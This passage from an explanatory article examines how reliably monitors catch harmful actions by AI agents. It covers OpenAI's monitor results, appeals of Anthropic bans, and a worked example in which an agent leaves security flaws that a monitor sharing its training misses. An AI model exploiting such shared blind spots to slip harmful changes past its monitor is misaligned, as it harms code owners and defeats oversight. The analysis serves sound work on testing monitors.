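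OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, a monitor that misses one in ten such cases would still have a 12% chance of catching them all. The comparison also excludes any cases that employees didn't notice.

People affected by a false alarm usually have a reason to object. Banned Anthropic users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 of the bans. But people can object only if they know what happened. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, on some requests about developing advanced AI models. According to Willison, it apologised after an outcry and began showing users when it switched them to a weaker model.

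Nobody appeals when a monitor misses a harmful action. The user may be pleased that the task is finished, and whoever is harmed may not know about it. When a platform misses a harmful post, other users can see it and report it, but there may be nobody else who sees an agent's changes to a company's private code.

An AI agent and its monitor may come from the same company and share much of their training, unlike a person who posts a joke and the classifier that removes it. The agent's most likely mistakes could therefore be the ones its monitor is most likely to accept.

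Suppose an agent leaves a security flaw in 500 of 10,000 programs. Its monitor misses 10% of the flaws in code from a variety of models, but 50% of this agent's flaws. A test on the varied code would predict 50 missed flaws, but the monitor would actually miss 250. Developers therefore need to test each monitor on the actions of the agent it will watch, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. A new version of the agent could start making mistakes that the existing monitor can't recognise.
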